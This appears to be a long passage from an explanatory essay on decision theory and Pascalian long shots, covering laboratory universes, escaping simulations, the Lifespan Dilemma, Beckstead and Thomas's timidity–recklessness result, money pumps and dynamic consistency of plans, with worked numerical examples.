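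It would also need to know whether success is desirable. An essay on Reducing Suffering argues that making universes would be very bad on several ethical views, because it would multiply torture and atrocity without end. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, a forum post, quotes Alan Dawrst, who expects many of the creatures in such universes to live short lives in the wild with far more pain than happiness.

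The post's own point is that people who sometimes argue for funding a project to reduce extinction risk, even if the model behind it has only a small chance of being right, need to explain why the same reasoning wouldn't direct all philanthropy towards creating or preventing laboratory universes. The problem doesn't depend on infinity, since it also arises with 3^^^3 universes. We also can't assume that the good and bad universes cancel out, because physics restricts which universes could arise, and each is unlikely to have an equal and opposite counterpart.

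### Leaving or influencing a simulation

Dai proposes that a superintelligence could look for much larger universes in which ours is a simulation. He thinks such simulations probably exist if the physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, or something like it, is true. Under that hypothesis, every mathematical structure exists, including universes with far more computing power than ours. Some may be so large that they contain a simulation of our universe that nobody intended.

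If we are in a simulation, the limits that physicists have measured are limits of the simulation. We can't infer from them how much the host universe could support, so this route avoids the 10¹²⁰ limit even if our physics is correct. But we must actually be in a simulation, and there must be a way out. Besides the ways out already described, *Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that the simulators might let us out because they want someone to talk to or play with. The host universe must also have resources to spare, and whoever gets out must be able to use them well.

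Dai adds that we might influence a larger universe without leaving ours, even if no one there is simulating us. Highly intelligent beings might work out what we would decide and act on it. In some universes, a device that answers otherwise uncomputable questions might give answers that depend on our choices. In these cases we would have an effect without causing it in the ordinary sense. Sandberg and Manheim rule out such influence by assumption, because they count only causal effects. They also cite the objection that Tegmark's other universes are unreachable and that no observation could falsify the hypothesis.

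Success also depends on the agent's own understanding, and Dai lists several mistakes that could waste the opportunity. The agent might never notice that it can affect larger universes, miscalculate the value of trying, or choose the wrong way of getting out. It might also not know how to value what it finds there, since its values took shape in a universe with quite different things in it.

### Which route to back

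If every route would take the agent to the ceiling of its utility function, the payoffs are equal and only probabilities matter. The agent should spend its next unit of resources on the route where that unit most increases the chance of success, after subtracting the chance of an equally large loss. Positronium does somewhat worse on this test because the work can wait, and laboratory universes do somewhat worse because they might be bad.

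Without a ceiling, the test gives less guidance. The odds need not fall as fast as the promised payoffs grow, so the agent will tend to favour whichever proposal promises the most, which is a poor way to identify good proposals.

None of these proposals comes with an estimate of how much a given amount of spending would improve its chances. An agent that committed to one today would be guessing, but it may not have to decide yet.

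### Betting now or learning more

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that an agent with a very large but bounded utility function should keep its options open, find out what is going on and stay sane. If there is a way to get a payoff of 3^^^3, he thinks this is a reasonable bet for maximising expected value, because it raises the probability of getting the payoff by whichever route turns out to be best. He thinks we can already say a lot about which actions make such a payoff more likely, even without knowing how the universe came to be so large. But he doesn't think the argument works for unbounded or infinite utilities, because he believes no argument does.

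Dai reaches similar advice when he asks whether his proposal is a form of Pascal's mugging. He is not sure. The reason we should not pay the mugger, once we find it, might also be a reason not to try to leave a simulation. But he does not think the analogy is close enough to make this highly likely, and he points out that getting into a position to work out the right answer is not equivalent to paying the mugger.

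The two cases do differ, but less than they seem to. A mugger demands an immediate decision based on the evidence he offers, while Dai's agent can take its time and gather evidence itself. But research also costs money. Someone who asks for a donation to study whether muggers tell the truth is asking for a smaller payment on the basis of the same vast payoff.

### What a signal is worth

A simple example shows how much investigation can add. Suppose an action, such as starting a laboratory universe, is good with probability 0.55 and equally bad with probability 0.45. It gains V in one case and loses V in the other. Acting now is worth

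0.55V − 0.45V = 0.10V

Now suppose that the agent can first do research that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. It will act only if the answer is favourable. There is a 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495 chance that the action is good and the research says so, and a 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 chance that the action is bad and the research wrongly approves it. The plan is worth

0.495V − 0.045V = 0.45V

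so the research adds 0.35V. All of this comes from the cases in which the answer is unfavourable and the agent holds back. Acting in those cases would lose 0.35V in expectation.

The next table gives the plan's value at different levels of research accuracy. It also covers an action that is equally likely to be good or bad.

| Accuracy of the research | Value if the action is good with probability 0.55 | Value if the action is good with probability 0.50 |
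|---|---|---|
| No research, act now | 0.10V | 0 |
| 55% | 0.10V | 0.05V |
| 60% | 0.15V | 0.10V |
| 75% | 0.30V | 0.25V |
| 90% | 0.45V | 0.40V |
| 100% | 0.55V | 0.50V |

In the case where the action is probably good, research is useful only if it is more than 55% accurate. Below that, the action would still look worthwhile after an unfavourable answer, so the research would never change what the agent does.

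The agent may do still better if it can also take the opposite action. If it expects others to create universes, it can respond to an unfavourable answer by stopping them. Stopping them would gain the 0.35V that creating the universes would have lost, and the whole plan would be worth 0.80V.

Bostrom's figures suggest that delay alone would lose the agent very little. He estimates that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, since galaxies last for billions. On that scale, a century's delay loses about a ten-millionth of the payoff. The greater danger is that the agent loses its chance to act while it waits. If acting now would secure the payoff for good, waiting is better as long as the probability that the agent can still act afterwards is above 0.10/0.45, or about 22%. With a 20% risk of extinction each century,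 the agent could wait six centuries for its answer and still do better than by acting today.

The hard part is finding research that is 90% accurate. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* suggests that research on laboratory universes is fairly promising, because we have our own universe as one example and can study how the laws and starting conditions of others might vary. Dai expects no empirical feedback about larger universes that might be simulating ours, so an agent could misjudge the accuracy of its own reasoning and never find out. Research can still be worthwhile when its accuracy is in doubt. If it is equally likely to be 90% accurate or no better than a coin toss, its average accuracy is 70% and the plan is worth 0.25V. But if the research were right only 40% of the time, the plan would lose 0.05V, and an agent that trusted its conclusions would have done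 better to act at once.

### How far this restores ordinary conduct

An agent that follows this advice would look fairly normal for a while. Building positronium computers, starting universes and leaving a simulation all require a civilisation to survive. Knowledge of physics, sound institutions and the ability to reason well about strange questions also help with all three. Bostrom concluded from his figures that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their overriding priority. Dai's main practical recommendation is to improve what he calls our collective "philosophical competence". He sees the arrival of advanced AI as the best opportunity to do this, and wants AI systems that can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them.

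A person who wants to do good research for decades also has reason to look after their health and friendships. Readers of *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* warned one another that someone who gives up everything else for an abstract cause may burn out and be of no use ten years later.

But the agent still values these things mainly for what they contribute to the long shot. If it never burned out, for example, it would not have this reason to keep up friendships. Suppose V is 10¹⁵, and spending the whole budget on schools would produce 100 units of ordinary value and raise the chance of the vast payoff by 10⁻¹². The indirect effect is worth 1,000 units, so the schools are worth 1,100 in total. Spending the same budget on care for dying patients might produce 1,000 units of ordinary value and have no effect on the long shot. The agent prefers the schools, even though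 the care would produce ten times as much ordinary value. With a large enough V, it would prefer the schools even if the care would produce a million times as much.

The option to investigate can make the agent less willing to spend on ordinary goods. Suppose its whole budget would buy a 10⁻⁹ chance of carrying out the action in the example above, with V still at 10¹⁵. Acting without research is worth 100,000 units and acting only on a favourable answer is worth 450,000, while spending the budget on ordinary goods is worth 100. If the action is as likely to be bad as good, acting without research is worth nothing, and the agent would buy ordinary goods instead. Research that is 90% accurate raises the value to 400,000, so the agent spends its budget on the long shot. An agent therefore cannot dismiss a route just because its good and bad effects seem to cancel, if it could find out which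 are more likely.

The ordinary behaviour also may not last, because it continues only while further research is worth more than acting. Once the agent has a favourable answer it trusts, it has no more reason to keep its options open, and it will spend whatever it was saving on the long shot.

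## How a series of attractive trades ends in almost certain loss

An agent that would reject a long shot offered outright may still end up with one through a series of small trades. Each trade looks like a clear improvement, even though the series as a whole looks like a mistake.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) describes a person with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. A powerful being called Omega offers a trade. For one penny, the long life becomes 10^(10^(10^10)) years, and the chance of getting it drops from 80% to 79.99992%. Omega then offers more trades for free, each of which adds another 10 to the tower of exponents and multiplies the chance of survival by 0.999999.

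The chance hardly changes from one trade to the next, but it halves about every 693,000 trades. After n trades it is 0.8 × 0.999999ⁿ, so it reaches 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ when

n = (1000 × ln 10 + ln 0.8) ÷ (−ln 0.999999) ≈ 2,302,360,798

By then the person has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of living 10^^2,302,360,800 years, a power tower of about 2.3 billion tens, and will otherwise die within the hour. For another penny, Omega will restore the original gamble, which leaves anyone who accepts two cents poorer than when they started.

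Yudkowsky credits the idea to an argument by Wei Dai against unbounded utility. Dai pointed out that an agent with no upper limit on the value of a longer life would swap an 80% chance of a very long life for a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of some longer one. A person can refuse that swap, but Yudkowsky noticed that a series of small trades leads towards the same tiny chance. Someone who accepts the trades and refuses the swap therefore has contradictory preferences.

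The trades are attractive even to an agent that values each extra year less than the one before. An expected utility maximiser should accept a trade if the new lifespan is worth more than about 1.000001 times the old one. If the agent's utility is the logarithm of its lifespan, the first trade raises that utility from 10 billion to 10^10,000,000,000.

One reader suggested a utility function that grows even more slowly because it reverses whatever operation Omega uses to build its numbers. For example, suppose utility equals the number of tens in the tower. Once the tower has a million tens, adding another isn't worth the risk, so the agent stops trading with a 29% chance of survival. But another reader replied that unless utility has a ceiling, Omega can switch to a faster-growing function. Doubling the number of tens at each trade would be enough in this case.

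Readers also objected that nobody should trust a stranger who promises such lifespans, and that a person might tire of living. Both objections are reasons to doubt that the trades are as good as Omega claims. But in the dilemma they are that good by stipulation, and the question is what the person should then prefer.

### The deathbed trades

Beckstead and Thomas use smaller numbers. A dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further trade again multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

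| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 99% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But after 50,000 trades the person almost certainly dies that night, when they could have stopped earlier with a 99% chance of ten billion years.

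### Why every theory has one of three faults

Beckstead and Thomas generalize this story into a result about theories that rank gambles. In their definitions, "x with probability p" means a gamble that yields the payoff x with probability p and nothing otherwise.

- A theory is timid if, however strictly one defines a slight decrease, there is some payoff x, and some probability p slightly above another probability q, such that no finite payoff with probability q is better than x with probability p.
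- It is reckless if, for any finite payoff x and any probability p above zero, some finite payoff with probability p is better than x for certain.
- It is non-transitive if it ranks A above B and B above C but does not rank A above C.

Every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive. We can prove this by showing that any theory that is neither timid nor non-transitive must be reckless.

1. Choose any sure payoff and any target probability, such as 100 happy years and one in a trillion.
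2. Since the theory is not timid, there is some definition of a slight decrease on which a large enough payoff always makes up for one. Suppose that a decrease of 0.1% counts as slight.
3. Lower the probability from 1 to 0.999, and raise the payoff until the new gamble is better than the sure thing. Then lower the probability by another 0.1%, raise the payoff again, and continue.
4. After finitely many steps the probability reaches the target. At 0.1% a step, one in a trillion takes 27,618 steps.
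5. Each gamble is better than the one before, so by transitivity the last is better than the first. Some finite payoff with a one in a trillion chance is therefore better than 100 happy years for certain. The same steps work for any other payoff and probability, so the theory is reckless.

In step 4, a decrease that counts as slight at one probability might not count as slight at another. If the permitted decreases shrank as the probability approached one half, the steps might go on forever without passing it. Beckstead and Thomas prevent this by requiring that all numbers within some small interval around any given probability count as close to it. Once the probability is within the interval around one half, one step takes it to exactly one half and the next takes it below. More generally, the range from the target to 1 is compact, so finitely many such intervals cover it.

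The proof doesn't assume expected utility theory. It applies to years of life, lives saved or anything else that can come in any finite amount. A mirror-image version applies to suffering. In that version, a reckless agent accepts many years of suffering for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a much longer period.

Yudkowsky compares the dilemma with Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which small improvements lead from a million happy people to a far larger population whose lives are barely worth living. He thinks Parfit's argument is persuasive because "barely worth living" is ambiguous. The deathbed trades don't rely on any such phrase, and Beckstead and Thomas add that probability has no natural boundary between high and low. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the move from rejecting timidity to accepting recklessness "just math", so a critic has to reject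 a premise.

### The link with unbounded value

An expected value maximiser is reckless if and only if value has no upper bound. The proof takes only a few lines, in which V(x) is the value of a payoff x.

If value has no ceiling, then for any payoff x and probability p, there is a payoff y worth more than 1/p times as much as x. Then p × V(y) is greater than V(x), so the agent prefers a chance p of y to x for certain. Conversely, if the agent is reckless, then for any payoff x and any number n greater than 1, there is some y such that a 1/n chance of y is better than x for certain. Then V(y)/n is greater than V(x), so y is worth more than n times as much as x. Since n can be arbitrarily large, value has no ceiling.

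An expected value maximiser with a ceiling on value is timid. Let M be the lowest such ceiling, and suppose the agent has a chance at a payoff worth more than 99.9% of M. It won't accept a 0.1% cut in its probability of success in exchange for any other payoff, because even one worth M would leave it with less expected value. *Lifespan Dilemma*, a short encyclopedia entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, accordingly says that rejecting the dilemma seems to require a bounded utility function or giving up expected utility.

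The higher the ceiling on such an agent's utility, the more trades it accepts. If its utility rises in proportion to its lifespan up to 10¹⁰⁰ years and then stays constant, it accepts 100 of the devil's trades and refuses the next, which leaves it a 90% chance of living. If the ceiling is at 3^^^3 years, it accepts about 7.6 trillion trades in total, including all 2.3 billion of Omega's, which leaves it a chance of survival of roughly 1 in 10^3,300,000.

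### Accepting the trades and rejecting the result

Many people prefer each ticket to the one before it, from ticket 1 up to ticket 50,000, but still prefer ticket 0 to ticket 50,000. Their preferences form a cycle, and the series of trades tests whether an agent has such a cycle.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the academic has contract A again and has lost $60, and the dean can start again. Someone with cyclic preferences over the devil's tickets can be exploited the same way. If they pay a penny for each improvement, one circuit costs $500.01, with 50,000 pennies for the trades and one more to get the first ticket back.

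A common reply is that an agent with foresight would see the exploitation coming and refuse to trade. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty) and *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz) construct schemes meant to exploit even these agents. An agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it whatever it later prefers. But *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) argues that rationality doesn't require this, and questions whether being exploitable proves an agent irrational.

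### Refusing a particular trade

An agent can avoid both the last ticket and the cycle by refusing one of the trades, and Yudkowsky insists that anyone who rejects the whole path has to do so. One of his readers would stop after some 12,600 trades, when the chance of survival had fallen to about 79%. Another would stop after about 64,500 trades, at 75%, where the drop from 80% is large enough to feel.

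An agent that stops at 79% refuses to let its chance fall to 78.999921% in exchange for any finite lifespan, however long. If it stops because it has already lost a whole percentage point, its choice depends on where it began, since it would presumably have accepted the same trade had it started at 79%. To rank the two gambles consistently, it must refuse the trade regardless of how it came to hold the 79% gamble.

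Omega's second series makes a stopping point harder to defend. The person now has an 80% chance of 10^^10 years. Omega offers 10^^(10^^10) years in exchange for a relative cut in that chance ten thousand times smaller than before. Someone who accepted the early trades in the first series but refuses this one has turned down a much better trade than those they accepted.

A ceiling on value gives the agent a less arbitrary reason to stop, since at some point it already has nearly everything it could want. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a ceiling creates other problems, including that what the agent should do may depend on distant lives it cannot affect. Schwitzgebel, who thinks decision theory fails when values are this large, can decline to give any general reason for stopping. But he must still keep his ticket or trade it each time the devil makes an offer, so he too must refuse some particular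 trade to avoid the last one.

Doubt about whether value has a ceiling may push an agent back towards recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that takes several theories of value seriously, each of which ranks gambles by expected utility. The agent ranks gambles the same way, and it never contradicts a ranking that all the theories share. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with every weight above zero. If one theory sets no ceiling on value, the sum ordinarily has no ceiling either.

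For example, an agent might give 99% of the weight to a theory that stops counting happy years after the first 100, and 1% to a theory that counts them all. Going from 100 years to 1,000 then raises its utility from 100 to 109. This is a 9% gain, and just over 0.1% would have been enough to justify the trade. The later gains are even larger, so the agent accepts every trade. It could avoid this by acting only on the theory it finds most credible, but then it would have to ignore the other theories even when they agreed with one another and the most credible one was indifferent.

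### Accepting the last ticket

A few of Yudkowsky's readers found it perfectly reasonable to accept the last ticket. Wilkinson defends the same conclusion, partly because those who avoid it must decline trade-offs that seem attractive. An agent that accepts the last ticket has consistent preferences and cannot be made to pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started.

Recklessness commits an agent to more than its choice of ticket. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, imagines a choice between two futures for all sentient life on Earth. One guarantees hundreds of millions of years of prosperity and justice. The other offers a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something better, and otherwise everyone dies immediately. A reckless agent that values such futures must choose the second if the better future is good enough. Beckstead and Thomas also show that recklessness conflicts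 with plausible principles about gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

Conversely, someone who is sure that the last ticket is worse than the first should conclude, if preferences are transitive, that at least one trade was bad, even without knowing which. They can still be 99.99% confident in each trade, because small doubts add up over 50,000 of them. Barrett finds recklessness so counterintuitive that none of the arguments for it, including this one, gives him much reason to accept it. But the trades all follow one pattern, so anyone who rejects one should explain how it differs from the others. Without that explanation, the case against the last ticket rests on intuition about a probability that nobody has much feel for.

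### Giving up transitivity

The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued at length that "better than" may not be transitive. If he is right, each of the devil's tickets can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept Temkin's view, but because their new objections are only to timidity and recklessness, they think their arguments could reasonably make someone more confident in it.

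This response preserves the judgments about the trades but doesn't determine what the agent should do. Suppose an agent prefers the later of two tickets when they are at most 1,000 trades apart, and the earlier one when they are further apart. It knows how many trades are coming and that its first refusal will end the series, so it reasons backwards from the last trade.

If there are 50,050 trades, the agent works out that it would stop at ticket 49,049, because carrying on from there would take it 1,001 trades further, to ticket 50,050. By the same reasoning, it would stop at ticket 48,048 to avoid going on to 49,049, and so on down in steps of 1,001 to ticket 0. So it refuses the first trade. If there are only 50,049 trades, every stopping point moves down by one, which leaves ticket 1,000 as the lowest, and the agent accepts 1,000 trades. One more offer from the devil at the end of the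 series, tens of thousands of trades beyond any the agent would accept, therefore determines whether it trades at all.

Acyclicity is a weaker requirement than transitivity. It requires only that if each gamble in a chain is better than the one before, the first is not better than the last. Tarsney shows that an agent that always refuses long shots violates even this. Suppose an agent always prefers a small sure gain to an extra 0.1 percentage points of probability of a superb outcome, however good that outcome is. It starts with the superb outcome guaranteed and gives up 0.1 points at a time. After 1,000 choices, it has 1,000 small gains and no chance of the superb outcome. If that outcome was worth far more than all the gains together, the agent ranks what it ends with below what it started with, even though it considered each cautious trade an improvement.

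Tarsney concludes that people who dislike recklessness should consider having incomplete preferences, which means that they sometimes have no preference between two options. Such an agent could hold a ticket and prefer neither to keep it nor to trade it for the next one. This is timidity under Beckstead and Thomas's definitions, because no payoff, however good, would make the agent prefer the next ticket. The agent avoids the cycle, but it needs some other way to decide whether to trade.

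### Why recklessness is not a failure to keep to a plan

The dying person may have got carried away if their preferences are cyclic. Such a person could plan to stop at ticket 100 and, on reaching it, want ticket 101. If the devil laid out all 50,001 tickets at once, this person could not settle on any, because for every ticket there would be another they preferred.

A reckless agent whose utility is proportional to years prefers the last ticket before the trading starts and would take it straight away if it could. Each trade is a step in its plan, so it would decline if the devil offered to return the first ticket for a penny. An agent whose utility is capped at 10¹⁰⁰ years is equally consistent. It would choose ticket 100 from the table and would also stop there if offered the tickets one at a time. Only an endless series would leave the reckless agent with no best ticket.

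The reckless agent would abandon its plan only if its ranking of the tickets changed along the way. The devil's offers give it no reason to change that ranking, because it learns whether its ticket works only after the trading ends.

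## Keeping to a plan as evidence about the universe arrives

An agent with a long project usually learns as it goes, unlike the person trading tickets with the devil, who learns nothing until the trading is over. A donor who funds positronium research may hear from astronomers that the universe is probably the wrong kind for it, and move the money to bednets. The donor may have planned all along to switch if such evidence arrived, even though the change may look like losing confidence in the plan.

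### Why the agent keeps to its plan

An agent never wants to depart from its best plan if it has one fixed utility function, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, gives every plan a finite expected utility, and knows some upper limit on the number of choices it will face.

Take the simplest case, in which the agent receives one piece of evidence and then makes one choice. A plan assigns an action to each piece of evidence that might arrive, and its expected utility is a sum with one term for each:

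P(e₁) × (expected utility, given e₁, of the action planned for e₁) + P(e₂) × (expected utility, given e₂, of the action planned for e₂) + …

The action planned for e₁ appears only in the first term, so the best plan contains an action with the highest expected utility given e₁. If e₁ arrives, the agent ranks its actions by that same expected utility, so it does what it planned. If two actions tie, it loses nothing by following the plan.

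With more choices, the agent reasons backwards from the last one, which the argument above covers. At the choice before that, the agent can predict what it will do next, so it knows what each present action would lead to. The same argument therefore applies, and so on back to the first choice.

Expected utilities have to be finite because an infinite term for one piece of evidence would swamp the others, and the agent could then plan anything for the remaining evidence. Goodsell's coin-tossing gambles have infinite expected value, so the agent wants to swap whatever it wins. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes two lottery tickets, A and B, that also have infinite expected value. If A turns out to be worth $4, B is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, or $4.57 on average. A player who learns the value of either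 ticket alone will pay a cent to swap it for the other. If the organisers reveal A, erase the player's memory of it and then reveal B, the player swaps twice and ends up with the original ticket, two cents poorer.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied agents whose way of valuing outcomes shifts with time. Suppose a person gives full weight to utility this year and half weight to utility in any later year. They prefer 150 units in eleven years to 100 units in ten, because 75 is more than 50. When the tenth year comes, the 100 units count in full and the 150 still count as 75, so they take the 100. Strotz showed that people who discount the future can be sure of keeping to their earlier plans only if the weight falls by the same proportion with every year of delay.

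Strotz described two remedies. A person can bind their later self, which he called precommitment, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning. He took his own nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly payments, although this meant giving up interest.

The economist Peter Hammond made consistency a requirement of rational choice. The book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes his principle that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour.

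It should not matter whether an agent settles on a whole plan at once or makes the same choices one at a time. Hammond showed that this principle, together with a continuity condition, leads to maximising expected utility. His later *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) also concerns finite decision trees.

Critics of expected utility think this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports the economist Mark Machina's objection that Hammond's principle requires an agent to value each branch of the tree separately from the branches it did not reach. People who reject expected utility already deny that an agent must do this. The objection matters for agents that follow Buchak's theory or ignore probabilities below a threshold, since they may not keep to their plans. It doesn't affect an expected utility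 maximiser, which values branches separately anyway.

### Changed actions and changed values

Suppose each unit of budget yields 100 units of utility when spent on ordinary goods. Spent on a speculative pursuit, it yields 10⁶ in a large universe and nothing in a small one. If the probability of a large universe is 1%, the pursuit has an expected utility of 10,000 per unit of budget, so the agent spends its whole budget on it. If the probability falls to 1 in 100,000, the expected utility is only 10, and the agent moves everything back to ordinary goods. The agent switches at 1 in 10,000, where both uses have an expected utility of 100.

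Now suppose the agent starts with a 1% probability that the universe is large, and will see the results of an astronomical survey before it spends anything. In a small universe the survey always reports "small". In a large one it mistakenly reports "small" once in 1,010 times. A report of "small" therefore lowers the probability of a large universe to 1 in 100,000, while a report of "large" raises it to 1.

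| Plan | Expected utility per unit of budget |
|---|---|
| Ordinary goods, whatever the survey reports | 100 |
| The pursuit, whatever the survey reports | 10,000 |
| The pursuit after "large", ordinary goods after "small" | 10,089 |

The best plan includes the switch, which the agent is 99% sure it will make. When it switches, its actions change completely, but only because the probability has changed. It still values the two yields at 100 and 10⁶.

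The agent has changed its action but not its values, because the earlier agent would also have bought ordinary goods if it had already seen the survey. Nor can the agent expect the survey to lower its probability on average, because the 99% chance of a large fall and the 1% chance of a rise to certainty average to the original 1%. If an agent expects to lose confidence whatever it observes, it should have less confidence now.

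If the pursuit would yield 10²⁰ in a large universe, the agent switches to ordinary goods only when the probability of a large universe falls below 10⁻¹⁸. Starting from 1%, it would need evidence about 10¹⁶ times as likely in a small universe as in a large one. Six surveys like the one above would provide this if their errors were independent. But if there is a one in a million chance that all such surveys share a flaw that makes them report "small" in any universe, the probability can't fall below about 10⁻⁸, however many surveys agree. The pursuit would still be worth 10¹² per unit, so ordinary evidence would almost never lead the agent to switch.

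Consistency therefore doesn't protect an agent from following a terrible plan. In "Pascal's Hell", a dialogue in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. On heads, Satan will create an enormous number of happy planets. On tails, everyone on Earth will suffer for fifty years, after which Satan will return with the same offer. He can make about 20 million offers before the Sun ends life on Earth, and the chance that the coin ever lands heads is far below one in a googolplex, or 10^(10^100). But the prize is so large that accepting still has the higher expected value. Pascal accepts and the coin lands tails, but he says he made the right choice given what he knew and looks forward to Satan's next visit.

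### Rescaling utility to fit what is attainable

An agent fails to keep to its plan if it adjusts its utilities to whatever it turns out to be able to attain. The problem arises when it rescales some utilities and not others, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number would leave all its choices unchanged.

In a variant of the example, the pursuit yields 10 per unit in a small universe instead of nothing, and the agent will learn the universe's size for certain before it spends. If a large universe has a 1% chance, the best plan is again to spend on the pursuit if the universe is large and on ordinary goods if it is small. This plan is worth 0.01 × 10⁶ + 0.99 × 100 = 10,099 per unit.

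Suppose the agent learns that the universe is small and redefines "vast value" as the most the pursuit can still achieve. It now assigns the pursuit a value of 10⁶ per unit of resources instead of 10, keeps ordinary goods at 100, and spends everything on the pursuit. By its earlier standard, it gets 10 per unit when it could have had 100.

If the earlier agent foresees this, it expects to lose 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 per unit, and it would give up anything worth less than that to bind its later self. It might give the money to a trustee with instructions to buy ordinary goods if the universe is small. It would accept even an 89% fee, charged only if the universe is small, because the remaining 11% would still do more good than spending the whole budget on the pursuit. But the later agent would pay to get the money back, and if the trustee accepted both payments, the agent would end up poorer and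 no better protected.

Without a trustee, the agent must use Strotz's consistent planning. Suppose the chance of a large universe is 1 in 20,000. An agent with fixed values would wait for the evidence, because waiting is worth 50 + 100 = 150 per unit. For the agent that expects to rescale, waiting is worth only 50 + 10 = 60, so it immediately buys ordinary goods worth 100 and gives up its chance of the vast payoff.

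Rescaling can also make a cautious agent reckless. Suppose an agent values lives in proportion to their number up to 1,000 and gives no weight to any beyond that. It then learns that a billion lives are attainable and moves its ceiling up to a billion. Offered 1,000 lives for certain or a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion, it now takes the gamble, which it values at 100,000 lives. Its earlier self would have valued the gamble at a tenth of a life. A low ceiling protects an agent only if the ceiling stays where it is when the agent learns more. (How to set the scales of several competing values is a separate problem.)

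### Waiting for ever

The consistency result also requires a limit on the number of choices. Suppose an agent can spend its resources now or wait, and each year of waiting doubles the payoff. The agent has a 90% chance of surviving each year and gets nothing if it dies before spending them. The expected payoff of spending after n years is then 2ⁿ × 0.9ⁿ = 1.8ⁿ.

| Year of spending | Payoff | Chance of surviving until then | Expected payoff |
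|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 35% | 357 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 12% | about 127,000 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 0.5% | about 6 × 10¹² |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 0.003% | about 3 × 10²⁵ |

If year 100 is the last year in which the agent can spend, it plans to wait until then, and it keeps to this plan if it survives, which is unlikely. If there is no last year, spending next year always looks better than spending now, so the agent never spends, and with probability 1 it dies with its resources unused. It will make only finitely many choices before it dies, but it can't reason backwards from the last one because it doesn't know which one that will be.

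Strotz mentions a miser who keeps postponing a planned purchase because his weights on the future shift as time passes. By contrast, the agent here prefers spending in year 51 to spending in year 50 both in year 0 and when year 50 arrives. It fails because there is no best plan for it to keep to.

With a ceiling on value, the agent in this example eventually stops waiting and spends its resources, though perhaps very late. If the initial payoff is one life and the ceiling is 3 × 10⁹³ lives, the agent waits until year 311, and it has about a 6 in 10¹⁵ chance of reaching that year. If the ceiling is 1,000 lives, it spends in year 10.

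An agent whose utility has a ceiling may still put off collecting a payoff forever if waiting is safe. In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky considers an agent whose utility can never exceed 1. Someone offers it 0.5 today, or 0.75 if it waits until tomorrow, or 0.875 if it waits until the day after, and so on. Waiting another day is always better, so the agent never collects. With a 10% risk of death each night, it would stop at 0.875, since 0.9 × 0.9375 is only about 0.84. Neel Krishnaswami, a reader of the post, pointed out that discounting later utility can also prevent endless delay when utility has a ceiling.

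### What binding can do

Arntzenius and colleagues analyse infinite series of choices using a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is banished from the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. Otherwise she wants as much apple as possible. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she is banished.

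If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should choose some finite number of them. She has infinitely many combinations to choose from and can improve any finite one by adding a piece, so no combination is best and she isn't required to take every piece. If there were only finitely many combinations, one would be best, and it would include every piece that improves whatever combination it is added to.

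If she decides about one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can, she could commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Merely resolving to stop there won't help, because she will have the same reason to take the next piece as she had to take the earlier ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself and is sure that taking one piece won't affect her later choices, she is rationally required to take every piece. They say that such agents suffer because they can't bind themselves, not because they are irrational.

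The binding also has to be extremely reliable. If Eve still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she will almost certainly take infinitely many.

The agent that keeps waiting could similarly bind itself to spend in year 20, for a 12% chance of a million times the original payoff. This is much better than never spending, but binding itself to year 21 would be even better. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that an agent with a ceiling on utility can at least pick a large number when no option is best. They think even this vague advice is unavailable without a ceiling. Binding saves the waiting agent from certain loss, but the date is arbitrary, and when it comes the agent would pay to be released.

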